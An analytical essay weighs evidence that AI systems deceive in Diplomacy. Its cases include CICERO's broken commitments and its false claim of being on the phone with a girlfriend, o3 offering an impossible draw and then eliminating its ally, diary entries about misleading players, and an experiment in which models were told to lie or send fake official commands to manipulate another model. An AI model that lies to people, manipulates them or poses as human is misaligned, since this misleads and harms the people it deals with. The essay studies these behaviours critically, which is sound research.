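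Park and colleagues define deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth, and the journal version, *AI deception* (2024), keeps that definition. They look for regular patterns of behaviour that people would call deceptive in a human, and do not require an AI system to have beliefs or goals. Deception in this sense is much broader than lying, since a player can create a false belief with a true statement and profit from it by keeping quiet.

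They give four main examples:

- **The North Sea.** Playing France, CICERO agreed with Germany on an invasion of the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England there, and reported back to Germany once England believed it.
- **The demilitarised zone.** In the same game, CICERO agreed with England to keep an area free of units, but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England.
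- **The attack on Russia.** Playing Austria, CICERO attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the player asked why, CICERO replied that it had expected Russia to make gains in Turkey and then betray it.
- **The girlfriend.** CICERO went offline for ten minutes because of a technical fault. When a player asked where it had been, it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

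Park and colleagues describe a clear pattern of broken commitments but do not calculate how often CICERO broke its commitments. Four examples from 40 games cannot show that it was less honest than its opponents, and Wongkamjan and colleagues' analysis of later games suggests that it broke fewer commitments per message than people did. The examples are better evidence against the claim that CICERO would never intentionally backstab.

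### Did CICERO just change its plans?

Lewis had already written that CICERO sometimes changes its mind, which is Meta's main defence. On this view, CICERO's messages matched its plans when it sent them, and it later found a better move.

That is a plausible account of the demilitarised zone and the attack on Russia, given how easily CICERO's plans could change after a message. CICERO broke both agreements, but the examples don't show that it already planned to break them when it made them. Its explanation to Russia provides little support for either side, because CICERO's intents contained only moves, so its language model could generate a reason unrelated to the planning engine's choice.

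The North Sea example is harder to defend. Park and colleagues argue that a change of plan cannot explain it, because CICERO had already agreed to the attack when it reassured England. *We need to talk about Cicero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests this by going through the messages in order. CICERO asks Germany which of them should advance, offers England support, and then tells Germany to move in, adding that England thinks it has CICERO's support. Each message could have matched CICERO's plan at the time if the plan kept changing between messages. The post accepts that this is possible, but calls it an absurd way to think about deception.

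The order of the messages therefore doesn't prove that CICERO lied to England. Knowing its intent when it wrote to England would settle the matter, but Park and colleagues argue from the messages alone. Even on the most generous reading, CICERO told Germany about England's false belief and left England to act on it. Its design made this likely, because one of its filters removed messages that would hurt its position, and a warning to England would have hurt it. The strongest argument for calling CICERO deceptive under Park and colleagues' definition is that it could be honest in each message and still leave players with false beliefs that helped it.

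The message about the girlfriend was false, and a change of plan is no defence for it. CICERO's honesty measures did not cover it because it wasn't about moves. The language model probably wrote it because people make that kind of excuse. It is hard to call the message a lie in the strict sense, since CICERO may have had no belief about where it had been, but it did encourage a player to think CICERO was human.

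Jonathan May, who worked on the study by Wongkamjan and colleagues, has a less sinister explanation for CICERO's misleading messages. In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), he calls what it writes during a game "garbage", made up of things Diplomacy players have said before and "not reflective of what it's actually doing". This is hard to reconcile with the experts' 93%. Both could be right if most messages matched CICERO's plan when it sent them but the plan often changed before the turn ended.

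Diplomacy's rules also allow lying. The LessWrong post describes the lies themselves as fairly harmless and mainly criticizes how Meta described them. The Conversation's *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans* argues that it is short-sighted to treat game-playing systems as benign, because their capabilities could spread to other products. CICERO can play only Diplomacy, so the concern is about its methods. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge this in their supplement, writing that the same control over messages could help someone learn a skill or defraud them of money.

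### Not telling players about the program

Meta decided not to tell CICERO's opponents that they were playing a program, so this concealment is not evidence about CICERO's own honesty. Bakhtin and colleagues wanted to test whether CICERO could pass for human and to stop players from favouring it or ganging up on it. They had some evidence that players might target it, because several players in their earlier experiments without conversation had tried to identify the program to attack it.

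After the experiments, the researchers told all the participants that CICERO was a program, asked for permission to publish their conversations and gave them a way to get in touch. Players could therefore refuse publication, but only after they had taken part. The secrecy had a good scientific reason, but it also made the girlfriend message more serious, since CICERO gave a false personal detail to someone whom the researchers had deliberately left unaware that it was a program. The same supplement mentions laws requiring bots to identify themselves in commercial or political settings as a safeguard against manipulation.

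### The four-way draw

Duffy's best-known example of deception comes from a game before the public launch. In his conference talk, he describes how Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro quickly reached 16 supply centres, two short of victory, with help from its ally, Anthropic's Claude Opus. To break up that alliance, OpenAI's o3 proposed a four-way draw, and Opus withdrew its support from Gemini to pursue a peaceful ending.

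The rules did not allow a draw. When o3 tried to win, Opus called it out, so o3 eliminated Opus and won, even though Gemini had come within one centre of winning. Duffy found an entry in o3's private diary in which o3 wrote that another player, apparently Germany, had been "deliberately misled" by a promise.

o3's offer of a draw is weak evidence of deception on its own, even though it looks like an obvious lie. In Every's interview, Duffy recalls that Claude also kept pushing for draws, although the instructions explicitly ruled them out. He takes Claude's proposals as sincere and o3's as a trick. The offers alone don't justify reading them differently, so the case against o3 depends on its other behaviour and on what it wrote in private.

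A betrayal alone would not prove a lie either, since it could come from a change of plan or a mistake with the orders. A mistake is much less likely if the model describes the attack in its diary before giving its orders. The best evidence of a lie would be an entry planning the attack before the promise was made, because an entry written between the promise and the orders could record a change of plan. An entry in which the model calls the promise a trick is stronger evidence than one that only mentions a planned attack, but if it was written after the promise, it is still a later account of what the model intended.

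The diary also may not describe what led the model to act. Park and colleagues discuss research in which a model gave elaborate reasons for picking a crime suspect, though its choices depended on race. Duffy told Shipper that people need to be able to rely on what a model writes in its diary or its reasoning, and said Anthropic was still working on this problem. His harness also prompts models to write down whether they intend to keep their agreements, which may encourage them to write like schemers.

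Still, the model rereads its recent entries before it chooses its orders, so a plan to betray someone can influence the next move even if the stated reasons are invented. CICERO's intents avoid part of this problem because they are the actual plans that guide its messages. But they cannot show why CICERO chose a plan or whether its messages were meant to mislead another player.

### Why Claude kept losing

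No Claude model won any of the games Duffy ran before the launch. Duffy called them "naively optimistic" and thought models such as o3 took advantage of them. In the Every interview, Shipper suggested that Claude lost because it was too honest. Duffy agreed, but the reason he gave was that Claude kept pushing for a draw.

Being honest and aiming for an impossible draw are different problems, because an honest player can still try to win, while a player that aims for an impossible draw will do badly even if it lies. Some evidence suggests that Claude was unusually friendly. Duffy and colleagues found that a model's relationships with other players generally got much worse as it gained supply centres, but Claude Opus 4 was an exception. Yet by October 2025, Duffy reported that Claude 4 was near the top of his leaderboard with both the ordinary and the aggressive prompts. Its early losses may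 have had more to do with the opponents and the set-up than with any lasting commitment to honesty.

According to the subtitle of the launch article on Every, the most successful models "learned to lie, deceive, and betray their fellow players". They did not learn this from the game, since none of them had trained on it. Scheming was also not the only way to win. Duffy told Shipper that Gemini 2.5 Pro also won, and he attributed its success to understanding its options and carrying them out well.

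### Counting broken promises

Duffy and colleagues tried to measure how often models break their word, which anecdotes like these can't show. They followed Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi-K2 and Mistral-Small, each playing France in eight games. One instance of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, looked for promises in the messages and sorted them into four types. When it found several possible promises, the researchers kept the one it was most confident about. A second instance then checked that promise against the orders that followed.

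The average share of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2. Duffy and colleagues call these "betrayal rates" and present the method as a way to measure deceptive behaviour. But the method does not use the diaries to establish what a model was planning, and it counts a failure to act as a broken promise. Lies, changes of plan and forgotten promises are therefore all counted the same way.

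The judging is also shaky. Duffy and colleagues tested it by having GPT-4o judge 50 messages at three randomness settings. The three judges agreed 84% of the time, with a Cohen's κ of 0.5, a measure that corrects for chance agreement. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 68% agreement, so the judges achieved only half of the possible improvement over chance, even though they were all the same model. Duffy and colleagues report no comparison with human judges.

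The types of promise give a better idea of what went wrong:

| Type of promise | Share of Gemini's promises | Share of Kimi-K2's promises | Broken by Gemini | Broken by Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence, such as non-aggression pacts | 14.7% | 13.3% | 18.9% | 49.3% |
| Neutrality | 41.8% | 30.4% | 10.4% | 29.9% |
| Offence, such as joint attacks | 25.2% | 47.9% | 59.8% | 61.6% |
| Support for another player's units | 18.3% | 8.4% | 65.8% | 71.8% |

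All four models broke promises of support and joint attacks most often. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood which promises would limit them most. A simpler explanation is that these promises are harder to keep. A model can stay neutral by doing nothing, but to support an ally it has to work out the correct order for itself.

Kimi-K2 made nearly twice as large a share of its promises about joint attacks as Gemini did, so its higher overall rate might just reflect the promises it chose to make. To test this, Kimi-K2's rate for each type can be combined with Gemini's mix:

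0.147 × 49.3 + 0.418 × 29.9 + 0.252 × 61.6 + 0.183 × 71.8 ≈ 48.4

Kimi-K2 would still have broken about 48% of its promises, so the mix of promises accounts for less than three points of the 16-point gap. Most of the rest comes from promises of defence and neutrality, which Kimi-K2 broke nearly three times as often as Gemini. A model usually has to act to break such a promise, so clumsiness is a less convincing explanation. Kimi-K2 was probably the less reliable partner in these games, but that does not establish that it was lying when it made its promises.

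### Can lying persuade another model?

Duffy and colleagues also tested whether deception works. They set up a position in which all six other players considered Turkey an enemy, and gave the model playing Turkey one round of talks to improve those relationships. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each took a turn as Turkey, while Mistral-Small played everyone else. The researchers told Turkey which method to use: reason, a sincere apology, lying, an appeal to empathy, an appeal to fairness, or a fake command, which disguised a message from Turkey as an official instruction that the recipient had to obey. They ran each method 20 times with each model.

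An attempt succeeded if another player stopped rating Turkey as an enemy. Lies succeeded 11% of the time and fake commands 31%. Lying and apologising did much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness, which hardly worked. GPT-4.1-mini had little success with anything except fake commands.

Duffy and colleagues find the success of deception concerning, and the fake command shows that Mistral-Small was easy to manipulate. The evidence that lying works is weaker, since lies failed nearly nine times in ten and a sincere apology also worked. The models were told to lie, so the experiment can't show how often they would lie without being told to. It also measured only what Mistral-Small wrote about Turkey, not whether Mistral-Small stopped attacking.

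### Honesty or winning

In the Every interview, Duffy gave developers a choice between a model that should succeed "above all else" and one that never lies to its user or to anyone the user deals with. His rule against lying and his check on orders apply to the second kind, whose orders would have to follow its messages "to the letter".

Duffy's check is almost the reverse of CICERO's design, which makes the message fit the plan but lets the plan change. The check would hold a model to its promise even if another player's message had since made keeping it foolish. It would probably have caught the attack on Russia, which CICERO's safeguards allowed.

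But a model could pass Duffy's check and still deceive people. A lie about having a girlfriend would pass, because no order could contradict it. o3's offer of an impossible draw might also have passed, because it was about how the game would end rather than a particular move. A model could also learn to make fewer or vaguer promises, which would give the check less to compare. And if the check relied on a judge like the one in the promise study, it would sometimes punish models that had kept their promises.
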